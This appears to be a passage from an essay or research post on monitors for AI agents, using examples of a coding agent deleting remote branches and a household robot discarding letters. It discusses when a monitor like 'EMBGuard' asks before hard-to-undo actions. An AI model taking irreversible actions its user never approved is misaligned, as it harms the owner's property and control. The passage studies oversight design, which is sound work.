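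Telling a monitor what the user meant is harder, because the user often hasn't decided. The programmer who asked for old branches to be deleted may not have thought about the remote ones. Similarly, someone who tells a household robot to clear the table may not have thought about the letters on it. Auto mode's instructions would translate quite easily to this case. The robot should ask before throwing the letters away, because that is hard to undo and the owner didn't mention them. But the monitor, like EMBGuard, would first need a description in words of what the robot was about to do. It would also have to let the robot throw away napkins without asking, or the owner would soon be approving every request out of habit.
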